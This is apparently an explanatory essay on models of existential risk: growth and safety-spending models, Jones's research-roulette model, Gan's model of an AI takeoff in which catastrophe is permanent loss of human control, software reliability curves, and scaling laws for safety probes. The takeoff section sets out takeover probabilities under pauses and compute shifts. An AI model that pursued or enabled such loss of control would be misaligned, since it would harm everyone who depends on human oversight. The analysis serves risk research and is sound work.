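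### How good does policy have to be?

In the model, growth leads to safety because the planner responds to it. If x never changed, the hazard would grow by 2% a year along with technology. X would then be infinite with or without stagnation, but stagnation would be safer over any finite period. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year, a growing society would have a 73% chance of surviving one century and a 7% chance of surviving two, compared with 90% and 82% for a stagnant one.

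A policy that follows a fixed timetable can be even worse, because faster technology may make a finite cumulative hazard X infinite, as in the example with hazard (1 + t)^(k−2).

A policy that lowers the consumed share more slowly than is optimal can still leave a positive probability of long-run survival. With technology growing at 2% a year, the share has to fall by more than εg/b, or 1% a year, for the hazard to fall. The planner lowers it by 1.2% a year. Starting from a hazard of 0.1%, lowering the share by 1.1% a year instead would reduce the long-run survival probability from 78% to 61%, and lowering it by only 1% a year would reduce that probability to zero. The gap between the optimal rate and the minimum required narrows as γ approaches 1 and disappears at γ = 1.

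Starting late reduces the chance of long-run survival less than persistently slow tightening does. If society began its sacrifices 50 years later than the planner would have, and then immediately matched her policy, that chance would fall from 65% to about 60%.

In a paper published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh gives several good reasons to expect real policy to fall short. Countries are tempted to leave the expense to one another, future generations have no representatives, and companies earn more from new capabilities than from restraint. Official estimates of the danger may be too low because so little data exists. And a government that prevents a catastrophe has nothing visible to show voters.

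Some of these failures raise the hazard without changing how fast it falls. If the planner believed the hazard was half its true size, the long-run hazard at any date would be 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as high, but it would still fall by 0.4% a year. The same is true if she counts only part of the value of survival, though the damage can be severe. Suppose she counts a twentieth of it, as a country with 5% of the world's population might if it acted alone. In the model, she then makes her first sacrifice more than a century later, when the hazard is around 1.6% a year. X is still finite, but the chance of long-run survival is only about 2%.

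A gap that keeps widening is more dangerous. If the weight the planner gives to survival shrank by 0.5% a year, perhaps because centuries without a catastrophe made people complacent, this would exactly cancel the long-run fall in the hazard, and X would be infinite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusions about growth depend on policy. They argue that slowing technology would reduce the cumulative hazard only if policy failed badly and for long enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching stricter regulation sooner. They also say the model does not support opposing the regulation of risky technologies, because its society eventually becomes safe through strict regulation.

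### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall in this way. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines the time of perils hypothesis, the view that existential risk will be high for a few centuries and then drop to a very low level. People who hold this view usually think that risk is high now because humanity has developed technologies of unprecedented destructive power. But future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall has to show why.

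By Thorstad's calculation, the value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century and that some action would cut this century's risk by a tenth. The action is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life if the risk stays that high for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, but only a tenth of one century if the drop comes after fifty centuries.

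He considers Aschenbrenner's earlier growth model among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but rejects it. Besides his objection that technology, rather than consumption, drives the worst risks, he argues that better safety technology may itself be dangerous. His example is asteroid deflection, which people could also use to send an asteroid towards Earth. He also doubts that societies will allocate resources as well as the model assumes.

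Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that the hypothesis has mostly lacked a strong defence, and offer their newer model as a defence that withstands his criticism. The model does deal with his point about consumption, because in it every advance in technology directly raises the hazard unless policy changes. The hazard still falls because of the planner's choices.

The disagreement is then about whether b exceeds ε, meaning that a society that stops raising its consumption can use new technology to become safer. One argument that it does is that society can always ban a new technology and go on living as before. But a ban only keeps the hazard from rising, which supports b being at least ε, and survival is impossible if the two are equal. A ban may not achieve even that if the danger comes from knowledge that anyone can use, such as the design of a pathogen. For b to exceed ε, technological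 progress has to make protection more effective faster than it makes the world more dangerous. Asteroid deflection is meant as an example where it doesn't.

The paper leaves out the other cases because the speed of growth would make no difference to survival in them. As with the hopeless case in the 2019 draft, leaving them out is not evidence that they are unlikely.

Even if b exceeds ε, the simulated decline is much slower than the one in the time of perils hypothesis. The hazard falls to 1% a century about 700 years from now, to 0.1% about 1,250 years from now, and to 0.01%, the level in Thorstad's most favourable example, about 1,800 years from now.

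## Models in which the danger ends: Jones's Russian roulette and AI takeoff

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, existing technology stays dangerous for as long as people have it, so stopping progress does not stop the hazard. In other models, the danger can end. In one by Charles Jones, society can give up the research that causes the danger. In Li Gan's papers on AI, the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level. When the danger ends, the cumulative hazard is finite however slowly safety spending grows.

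### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of technological risk in 2014. State risk accumulates for as long as society stays at a given level of technology. For example, an accident with a nuclear arsenal could start a war in any year, whether or not anyone improves the weapons. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level, as when a laboratory trains an AI system more capable than any before it.

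Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the state risk per year at that level, and k(A) the step risk per unit of advance. The hazard rate is then

δ(t) = h(A) + k(A)·dA/dt.

To find the cumulative hazard while technology rises from A_start to A_end, replace dt with dA/(dA/dt). This changes the variable of integration from time to technology:

X = ∫ h(A)/(dA/dt) dA + ∫ k(A) dA.

The state-risk integral contains 1/(dA/dt), the time spent on each unit of technology. The speed cancels out of the step-risk integral, so only the starting and ending levels of technology matter. Gan applies the same identity to an AI laboratory in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

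Suppose an advance carries a state risk of 0.05% a year and a total step risk of 0.05, however long it takes. If it takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard X is 0.1 and the chance of surviving the advance is 90%. Making the same advance in 50 years halves the accumulated state risk and raises the chance of survival to 93%. Taking 1,000 years lowers it to 58%.

This assumes that haste does not make each step more dangerous. If it does, k also depends on speed, and going faster can raise the total.

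### Russian roulette

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016) describes an economy in which the only risk is step risk. Each generation inherits a stock of knowledge and decides whether to do research. Research kills the generation with probability π and otherwise raises consumption by a fraction ḡ. Without research, consumption stays the same and nobody is in danger.

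In this version, another generation is born after a disaster, so civilization continues. But in the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones also interprets a similar model as one in which a disaster ends civilization. Catastrophe is then certain if the economy keeps growing, but civilization survives forever if growth stops before a catastrophe happens.

On the existential reading, the chance of surviving N rounds of research is (1 − π)^N. Those rounds multiply technology, which here is the same as consumption, by (1 + ḡ)^N. For small π and ḡ, eliminating N gives

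survival ≈ (A_end/A_start)^(−π/ḡ).

If π is instead the risk per unit of logarithmic growth, rather than per round, the exponent is simply −π.

With a ḡ of 2% and a π of 0.1%, the exponent is about −0.05. The chance of surviving is 97% for a doubling of technology, 89% for a tenfold rise, 71% for a thousandfold rise and 50% for a millionfold rise. If each round takes a year, the hazard is 0.1% a year and the millionfold rise takes about 700 years. If each round takes two years, the same rise takes about 1,400 years, but the chance of surviving it is still 50%.

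Unlimited growth makes the long-run survival probability zero, however slow the growth is. Even if technology grows only as t^m, the hazard is proportional to m/t, and the total still grows without limit. For X to be finite, either growth has to stop or level off, or each doubling has to be safer than the last. If each doubling carried half the risk of the previous one, all future doublings together would add twice as much as the first.

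### When society stops

A generation does research if its expected utility is higher with research than without it. For small steps, Jones writes this condition as

ḡ > π/(1 − π) · u(c)/(u′(c)·c).

The ratio u(c)/(u′(c)·c) is the value of a period of life as a multiple of consumption. With the utility function that Aschenbrenner later used, the ratio equals ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c when the utility curvature γ is 1.

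As in Aschenbrenner's model, this ratio keeps rising if γ is 1 or more, so eventually one more round of growth is not worth even a tiny chance of death, and research stops. If γ is below 1, the ratio levels off, and research continues forever unless π is large relative to ḡ.

The table applies Jones's exact condition to the same example, with a period of life initially worth four times consumption. Research stops once that value reaches about 20 times consumption.

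| γ | Consumption when research stops, relative to the start | Rounds of research | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Research never stops | Unlimited | 0 |
| 1 | 7 million times | 798 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 13 times | 130 | 88% |
| 2 | 4.2 times | 72 | 93% |

Jones's model gives a different result for γ = 1 than Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which the hazard falls as 1/t and catastrophe is certain. Their planner can only reduce the hazard, whereas a generation in Jones's model can eliminate it by giving up growth.

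The total hazard can stay finite even if growth never stops. In the 2010 draft, each generation chooses its own growth rate g and faces a cumulative hazard proportional to g. When γ is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.1·g, every generation multiplies consumption by five and runs a 33% risk of catastrophe. When γ is 2 and a period of life again starts out worth four times consumption, growth is 52% in the first generation, 22% in the next and 10% in the one after. Growth never quite reaches zero, but consumption levels off at 2.2 times its starting value. Total growth is therefore finite, so the total hazard across all generations, X, is about 0.09 and the long-run survival probability is 91%.

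The evidence on whether γ is high enough is mixed. Jones cites two studies that tracked the value of life over time and found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of around 2. He also cites a review of many studies in which it rose less than in proportion to income, which would suggest a γ below 1. The studies over time seem more relevant to the model, which describes how a society's choices change as it grows richer.

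Even a high γ would not be enough if existing technology carried a lasting state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast this case with models where stagnation is perfectly safe. Every later generation also has to keep the research stopped. If each had even a small fixed chance of resuming it for a while, the number of dangerous rounds would have no limit.

### Research that saves lives

Jones regards the roulette model as incomplete because research can also make the world safer. His richer model has the same two-sector structure as Aschenbrenner's later one, with life-saving goods in place of safety goods. The mortality rate is

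δ = h^(−β),

where h is now the amount of life-saving goods per person. This is power-law decay with a danger exponent of zero, because consumption does not raise mortality in this model. Any steady exponential growth in h is therefore enough to make the cumulative hazard finite.

Jones finds that h grows exponentially under the optimal policy for every value of γ. If γ is above 1 + β, the value of life rises so quickly that nearly all workers and scientists eventually move into the life-saving sector. If γ is below 1 + β, they move out of it, but population growth and new ideas still raise life-saving goods per person, at a slower rate.

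Suppose the underlying growth rate is 1.8% a year and population growth is 1%, as in Aschenbrenner's simulation, and β is 0.3. Jones's formulas then imply that mortality eventually falls by 0.54% a year when γ is above 1.3 and by 0.29% when γ is 1 or less. If we treat mortality as the hazard of a catastrophe, and it starts at 0.1% a year and falls at these rates from the outset, the long-run survival probabilities are 83% and 71%. In Aschenbrenner's model, which adds a danger that grows with consumption, survival is impossible if γ is 1 or less and the danger exponent is larger than the safety exponent.

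Jones meant δ to be ordinary mortality, and taken literally the formula lets some people live forever. If a person's risk of dying started at 1% a year and fell by 0.54% a year, the chance of never dying would be 16%. The 2010 draft allows for an additional mortality rate that technology cannot reduce. If that rate is positive, it puts a floor under the risk, and everyone dies eventually.

Since the model concerns ordinary deaths, Jones can estimate β from data. In the United States between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending rose by 4.1% a year. The ratio is 0.29, which he considers probably too high because it credits the whole decline to health spending. His more careful study with Robert Hall found values between 0.10 and 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. It is unclear how well these estimates carry over to catastrophes, since medicine, unlike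 catastrophe prevention, can learn from millions of deaths a year.

### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a short period of very rapid progress in AI. Capability, F, rises from 0, where an AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where an AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the rise takes 18 months. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and the laboratory uses half of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

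The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard per month is

δ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·exp(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both the state risk and the step risk at every later capability level. This is exponential decay, as in Jones's curve for spending on AI risk, but the hazard depends on everything learned so far instead of the current budget.

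With 5% of computing power in safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Extra computing power speeds this up only modestly, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share devoted to safety. A laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety, 20 times as much, would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

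At full speed, danger grows much faster than knowledge. The hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. The cumulative hazard is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Half of the cumulative hazard is from state risk and half from step risk, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months.

The 75% is an input to the model, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The project supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, or around 40% if independent assessors limited each company's risk. It says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

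Gan also uses the 40% figure to set the productivity of safety research. He treats the assessors' regime as an initial 12-month pause in which safety research continues but computing power doesn't grow. The pause adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by 0.36 and cuts the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds another 0.02, for a total of 0.51 and a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan sets the monthly rate at 0.086 to produce this result. He derives this rate of learning from a judgment about policy, and nobody has measured it directly.

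### From 75% to 51% or 8%

In his paper on allocating computing power, Gan lowers the figure from 75% to 51% by moving computing power from customers to safety. Capability research keeps its share, so every new level of capability arrives on its original date. The laboratory moves more computing power early on, when safety knowledge protects more of what follows and customers lose less. Overall, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

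The reduction to 8% requires a much more drastic policy, which Gan calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of services over five years and all of it over the first two.

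The 75% and 8% risks are not directly comparable because they assume different productivities for safety research. The 75% is the risk at full speed with Gan's fitted productivity, at which this policy reduces the risk to 2%. The 8% is the risk under the policy if productivity is 0.69 times the fitted value. If productivity were any lower, the policy would not keep the hazard under his chosen limit of about 0.05 a month. At 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's formulas imply a risk of about 88% at full speed.

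Both policies depend on safety research producing knowledge. If it produces none, slowing capability research only prolongs exposure to state risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety. In Gan's scenario, a version of this proposal that delays the endpoint by a year would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research produced no knowledge.

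A pause is different, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Even with no safety learning, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would wait at a level with little state risk and then pass more quickly through the dangerous levels. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on haste not affecting step risk, and critics of pauses worry about this sort of sudden catching up.

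The best time to slow down is disputed. The AI Futures Project prefers extra time late in the takeoff, when going too quickly is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Gan compares the benefits and costs of a short pause with the expression

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead (not technology, as before) and w is the state risk of waiting. With the usual safety share, a month's pause at the very start saves 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.12 of cumulative hazard. The value falls over time and turns negative at month 15.9. By Gan's formulas, about two thirds of the cumulative hazard still lies ahead at that point, but the current system has become so dangerous that a month of waiting adds more hazard than the new knowledge would remove.

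That result assumes a constant rate of learning and knowledge that never goes out of date. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of all knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. In this comparison, Gan moves the capability researchers' computing power into safety during the pause. Even under these assumptions, which favour waiting, starting the pause then instead of immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

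### What if the danger continues?

X is finite in these scenarios because Gan stops counting when capability reaches its endpoint. The hazard is still substantial at that point, and at full speed it is 1.2 a month. Step risk ends when capability stops rising, but the state risk of 0.6 a month would remain if the final system stayed in use and nothing else changed. At that rate, the probability of survival would halve in about five weeks.

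Gan stops there because an extremely capable AI still under human control might help make its successors safe. That is possible, but the model assumes it rather than deriving it. A variant in Gan's allocation paper lets a fraction ξ of the final state risk persist and shrink as knowledge grows.

Extending this variant over an infinite future brings back the convergence test. Suppose that capability stays at its endpoint and S keeps growing linearly, by 0.086 a month. The remaining hazard then falls exponentially, and its total is

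0.6ξ/0.086, or about 7ξ.

If all of the state risk persists after a full-speed takeoff, the long-run survival probability falls from 25% to about 0.02%. If a tenth persists, it is 12.5%, and if a hundredth persists, it is 23%.

Learning first makes a much larger difference if the danger continues. Under learn-then-replay at the lower productivity, the final state risk is only about 0.025 a month. Even if all of that risk persists and the laboratory returns to its usual 5% safety share, the remaining hazard adds about 0.41 to X. This lowers long-run survival from 92% to 61%, compared with 0.02% after a full-speed takeoff at the higher productivity.

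But safety knowledge may not keep growing linearly. If it grows with the logarithm of all research done so far, and monthly research is constant, S grows like c·ln t. Then exp(−S) is proportional to t^(−c), so the remaining total is finite only if c exceeds 1. With t counted in months from the start of the takeoff, the total after month 18 is 18 × 0.6ξ/(c − 1).

The table assumes a full-speed takeoff after which 1% of the state risk persists. With c = 1.55, knowledge initially grows at 0.086 a month, as in the linear case. The percentages include the 25% chance of surviving the takeoff itself.

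| Growth of S after the endpoint | Survival 10 years later | Survival 100 years later | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.086 a month | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 1.55·ln t | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| ln t | 20% | 16% | 0 |
| None | 12% | 0.02% | 0 |

If the laboratory stops learning, the hazard stays constant and long-run survival is impossible, however much the laboratory learned before. The same happens if old knowledge goes out of date at a constant percentage rate while research adds a constant amount, because S then levels off.

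All of this also assumes that capability stops rising. According to Gan's formulas, the hazard before any protection from safety knowledge is doubling about every 12 days by the end of a full-speed takeoff. Even if the laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, it would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard. If capability kept rising and the hazard kept growing at that pace, safety research could not catch up, and X would be infinite.

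## Software testing: failure rates measured against effort

The decay laws in the growth and takeoff models are assumptions, because nobody can rerun history with different safety budgets and count the catastrophes. Software engineers can come closer to that experiment by running a program, counting its failures, fixing the flaws that caused them, and fitting a curve that predicts how many failures remain. They have fitted these curves, called software reliability growth models, since the 1970s. The failure rate decays exponentially in some of the models and as a power law in others.

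Let H be the total hours the program has run in testing so far, and let m(H) be the expected number of failures up to that point. The slope of m is the failure rate, which corresponds to the hazard. If testing and repair continued forever, the expected number of future failures would be m(∞) − m(H). In many of the models, failures follow a Poisson process, so the probability of never seeing another failure is exp(−(m(∞) − m(H))). This is the long-run survival formula with expected future failures in place of X, so the probability is again above zero only if that number is finite.

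### Three curves

| Model | Expected failures, m(H) | Failure rate | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | N·(1 − exp(−rH)) | Nr·exp(−rH) | N |
| Musa–Okumoto | c·ln(1 + H/θ) | (c/θ)/(1 + H/θ) | Infinite |
| Duane | c·H^p, with p between 0 and 1 | cp·H^(p−1) | Infinite |

The Goel–Okumoto model assumes that a program starts with N flaws, each of which causes failures at the same rate r until someone repairs it.

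The second curve comes from *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (Musa and Okumoto, 1984). In this model, each failure that engineers find and repair lowers the failure rate by the same percentage, so the rate decays exponentially in the number of failures found. But that number grows only as the logarithm of the amount of testing, H, so the rate falls as 1/H.

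Duane's curve, which Crow later turned into a Poisson model, falls more slowly than 1/H. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* says that no underlying theory predicts the curve's two parameters before testing begins.

Suppose that testers find 60 failures in the first 100 hours and 30 in the next 100. All three curves can match these numbers exactly:

| Model | Failures by 300 hours | By 2,000 hours | By 10,000 hours | In total |
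|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 105 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 110 | 219 | 317 | Infinite |
| Duane | 114 | 346 | 887 | Infinite |

After another 100 hours the predictions still differ by only nine failures, which random variation could easily hide.

*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996), a report on testing at Tandem Computers, accepts that no real program contains infinitely many flaws, but points out that developers rewrite code long before they have found every flaw. A model that predicts infinitely many failures may therefore fit for as long as anyone uses the program. Lecture notes from Colorado State University (2020) call the "infinite" label misleading because the Musa–Okumoto curve applies only while the predicted number of failures is below the number of flaws.

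### Which curve fits real projects?

Wood tried nine models at Tandem and found that the exponential curve gave the most stable and accurate predictions. For three sets of releases, it predicted 33, 33 and 10 remaining defects, and customers found 34, 28 and 9 in the first year. But Wood had to adjust the data or the method for each release, and one year of field use provides little evidence about defects that take decades to appear.

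A larger comparison favours Musa–Okumoto for commercial software. Ullah, Morisio and Vetro’ (2013), in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted eight models to the first two thirds of each of 50 datasets and predicted the rest. The table shows how often a model both fitted well and predicted the final number of failures to within 10%.

| Data | Musa–Okumoto | Goel–Okumoto |
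|---|---|---|
| Testing before release, commercial software | 12 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Failures in use, commercial software | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Open-source software | 1 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The logarithmic Musa–Okumoto model usually predicted too many failures in open-source software. The Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped and predicts a finite total number of failures, did best there but succeeded on only 8 of the 18 datasets. *Predictability of software-reliability models* (Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma, 1992), an earlier comparison, found that Musa–Okumoto predicted well on most of its datasets.

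*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (Mičko, Chren and Rossi, 2022) fitted nine models to 383,788 defects from 88 open-source projects. Duane's curve explained 96.3% of the variation on average, against 93.5% for Goel–Okumoto and 93.1% for Musa–Okumoto. These figures measure how well the models fit past data, not how well they predict new defects. A second measure of fit, which penalises extra parameters, showed no significant difference among the nine models.

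The log-logistic curve had the highest average, at 97.9%. It predicts a finite total of N failures, with N/(1 + (H/θ)^κ) still to come. For large H, its failure rate therefore falls as H^(−(κ+1)), a power law steeper than 1/H. So a power-law failure rate in testing does not by itself imply an infinite number of failures.

*Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling* (2025) compared six models on 60 datasets, and the simple exponential was not the best on any of them. In all six models the expected total number of failures is finite, so the comparison could not favour a model in which it is infinite.

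Abdel Ghaly (1986) concluded from several datasets that engineers should not trust any one reliability model in all cases. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) found that there was still too little data to tell whether researchers had a good general model.

### How flaws of different sizes produce a power law

If a flaw causes failures at rate r per hour of testing and engineers repair it after the first failure, it has probability exp(−rH) of surviving H hours, so it contributes r·exp(−rH) to the expected failure rate. Each flaw's contribution decays exponentially, but the sum over many flaws does not unless they all have the same r, because testing removes the flaws with high r first and leaves those with low r.

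Suppose that the rates of N flaws follow a gamma distribution, whose density f(r) is proportional to r^(s−1)·exp(−θr) for some positive s and θ. The expected fraction of flaws that survive H hours is

∫ exp(−rH)·f(r) dr = (θ/(θ + H))^s = (1 + H/θ)^(−s).

Multiplying by N gives the expected number of flaws left. The failure rate is the speed at which this number falls:

(Ns/θ)·(1 + H/θ)^(−k), where k = s + 1.

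A mixture of exponentials has become a power law. Wood's nine models include a version of this one, which Littlewood proposed in 1981.

For example, take 100 flaws with s = 0.5 and θ = 100 hours. About 71 are left after 100 hours of testing, 30 after 1,000 and 10 after 10,000. If all 100 flaws were the same size and the program's initial failure rate were unchanged, only 0.7 would be left after 1,000 hours. An exponential curve fitted to the first few hours would therefore predict far too few remaining flaws.

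Since s is positive, k is always above 1, and the expected total number of failures is finite. It equals N, because each flaw causes one failure before its repair. A k of 1 or less requires infinitely many small flaws. Suppose flaws are grouped by failure rate, with each group covering rates half those of the group before. The Musa–Okumoto curve, which has k = 1, corresponds to a program with an endless series of such groups and about equally many flaws in each. Under Duane's curve, each group has more flaws than the one before, and 50% more in the example with 60 and then 30 failures.

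*A finite number of flaws also limits the failure rate.* For any given H, the contribution r·exp(−rH) is largest when r = 1/H, where it equals 1/(eH), with e about 2.718. N flaws together can therefore contribute at most

N/(eH).

*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this bound, which holds for any distribution of flaw sizes. The derivation assumes that the program's inputs stay similar over time, that testers notice every failure and repair the flaw immediately, and that repairs do not affect other flaws. A program that starts with 100 flaws should fail at most once every 272 hours on average after 10,000 hours of testing. In the gamma example, it would fail about once every 2,000 hours.

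The bound falls only as 1/H, so its integral is infinite. The total is finite because no set of flaws can keep the failure rate at the bound. To reach the bound after 100 hours of testing, every flaw would have to cause a failure once every 100 hours on average, and testers would soon find nearly all of them.

Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* uses the same approach to calculate the worst-case probability that a program will run for a further period without failure. With one flaw, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing has at least a 75% chance of running another 10,000 hours without failure. With ten flaws, the guarantee drops to 0.75^10, or about 6%. For an unlimited period, it drops to zero even with one flaw, because the flaw may cause failures so rarely that testing almost certainly missed it.

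### How much flaws differ in size

Adams's data on IBM software failures give an idea of how widely failure rates vary in practice. Adams fitted a power law, but Mullen later found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve, fits better. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) lists Mullen's estimates of σ, the standard deviation of those logarithms, which range from 2.56 to 3.51 for five IBM products.

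When σ is 3, the middle 95% of flaws differ in failure rate by a factor of up to about 130,000. Half of the initial failure rate comes from the 1 in 740 flaws with the highest rates, and the half of flaws with the lowest rates contributes about 0.1%. Finding and fixing a few flaws would make such a program much more reliable but leave almost all of its flaws in place.

Bishop and Bloomfield suggest that this spread comes from the structure of programs. A program reaches a flaw only if it takes the right turn at every branch on the way, so the chance of reaching the flaw is a product of many probabilities. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve, which would make the chances roughly log-normal. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used for antenna design. The execution rates of its parts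 roughly followed a log-normal distribution, with a σ of about 2.5.

A wide spread of failure rates also explains why an infinite model can fit a program with finitely many flaws. Under a log-normal distribution, a range of failure rates that spans a factor of e contains at most N/(σ·√(2π)) flaws, or 13% of them when σ is 3, and neighbouring ranges contain similar numbers. Multiplying the testing time by a given factor then uncovers roughly the same number of flaws each time, as under Musa–Okumoto, and the failure rate falls roughly as 1/H until few flaws are left. Bishop and Bloomfield use the same fact to tighten their bound from N/(eH) to N/(σ·√(2π)·H), which is almost three times lower when σ is 3.

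Some failures do not come from removable flaws. NASA's *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* describes a two-phase model for equipment, in which early failures die out exponentially and leave a constant failure rate. It applies this model to a dataset of 56 failures that Crow had used to illustrate reliability growth. Because the constant rate never falls, the expected total number of failures is infinite.

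### From testing to safety spending

Testers learn from failures and continue, but a civilization cannot do this after an existential catastrophe. In the gamma example, an average of ten flaws remain after 10,000 hours. That may be acceptable in a program, but if any further failure were fatal, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about one in 36,000.

In software, the rate at which a flaw causes failures is also the rate at which testers find it. Testers therefore find dangerous flaws easily, and N flaws cause at most N failures. The two rates can differ for catastrophes. If a danger strikes at an initial rate of 0.1% a year and safety work has a 1% chance each year of removing it, its expected contribution to X is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. If the chance of removal is only 0.01% a year, the contribution is 10. A finite list of dangers still gives a finite X if safety work can eventually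 remove each of them, but X can be far larger than the number of dangers.

Testing time also differs from spending. At Tandem, only hours of processor time gave credible predictions; calendar time and the number of tests did not, because some tests ran in under a minute and others took a day. If harder tests cost more per hour, the failure rate falls more slowly with spending than with testing time.

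Growing budgets can also change which models give a finite total. Musa–Okumoto and Duane give infinite totals when failures are counted over unlimited hours of testing, but what matters to users is the failure rate per year of use. If people use a program at a constant rate while total testing grows exponentially at rate g, its failure rate falls at rate g under Musa–Okumoto and (1 − p)g under Duane, so the expected number of failures in use is finite under both. This is the growth-rate condition again, with accumulated testing in place of annual spending and a safety exponent β of 1 for Musa–Okumoto and 1 − p for Duane. In the earlier example, 1 − p is 0.415, so if use grew by 1% a year, testing would have to grow by more than 2.4% a year to keep the total finite.

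All of these curves assume a fixed program. Wood notes, as do Mičko and colleagues, that developers keep adding code during testing and that repairs introduce new flaws. If each repair adds q flaws on average, the expected total rises from N to N/(1 − q). The increase is only 11% when q is 0.1, but the total is infinite when q is 1 or more. New versions can do more damage than faulty repairs. If they add one flaw per 1,000 hours of testing forever, the failure rate cannot settle below one per 1,000 hours, because every flaw eventually causes a failure. A society that keeps inventing dangerous technology is in a similar position, and has to find dangers ever faster or add fewer of them.

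### Measurements on AI systems

Engineers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) fits reliability growth models to counts of AI failures. But *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models have no explicit specification, so it is often unclear what counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) think the established principles are usable but call for new measurements because AI systems change quickly.

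Two papers from October 2026 measure how safety effort pays off, though neither measures the risk of a catastrophe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, study small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect, for instance, false statements or harmful requests. The effort is the number of labelled examples, D. The error is roughly the chance that a probe ranks a random harmless example as more suspicious than a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, and found that for one type of probe the error closely follows

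floor + (0.5 − floor)/(1 + D/D₀).

The removable part of the error falls as a power law with an exponent of 1, as in the Musa–Okumoto curve. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, D₀ is about 1,250 labels when the task is to detect false statements. Under the fitted law, the error is about 0.30 with that many labels, 0.13 with about 12,500, and 0.10, almost the floor, with about 125,000.

A larger model can lower the error floor that remains however many labels are added. Within Qwen2.5, the measured error with a million labels falls from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the one with 72 billion parameters, or about 14% with each doubling in size. If the hazard were proportional to this error and the model stayed the same, no number of labels would make the cumulative hazard finite. Larger models could keep lowering the error, but they may also be more dangerous.

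Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the amount of safety training needed to reach a fixed failure rate grows with model size. Canale found no earlier paper that measures this directly. Canale's first measurement uses public data on text classifiers of eight sizes, trained to resist inputs that attackers have altered to fool them. On a spam-detection task, the computing power needed to reduce the attackers' success rate to 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model twice as large needs about 1.5 times as much.

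This exponent corresponds to ε/β in the growth-rate condition, with model size in place of consumption and training effort in place of safety spending. If a power law holds, the target should not affect the exponent. Canale finds exponents of 0.58 for a 5% target and 0.47 for a 20% target, which is roughly consistent with a power law. Aschenbrenner's illustrative values give a ratio of 1.33, but they concern consumption and the survival of civilization, so classifier data cannot test them.

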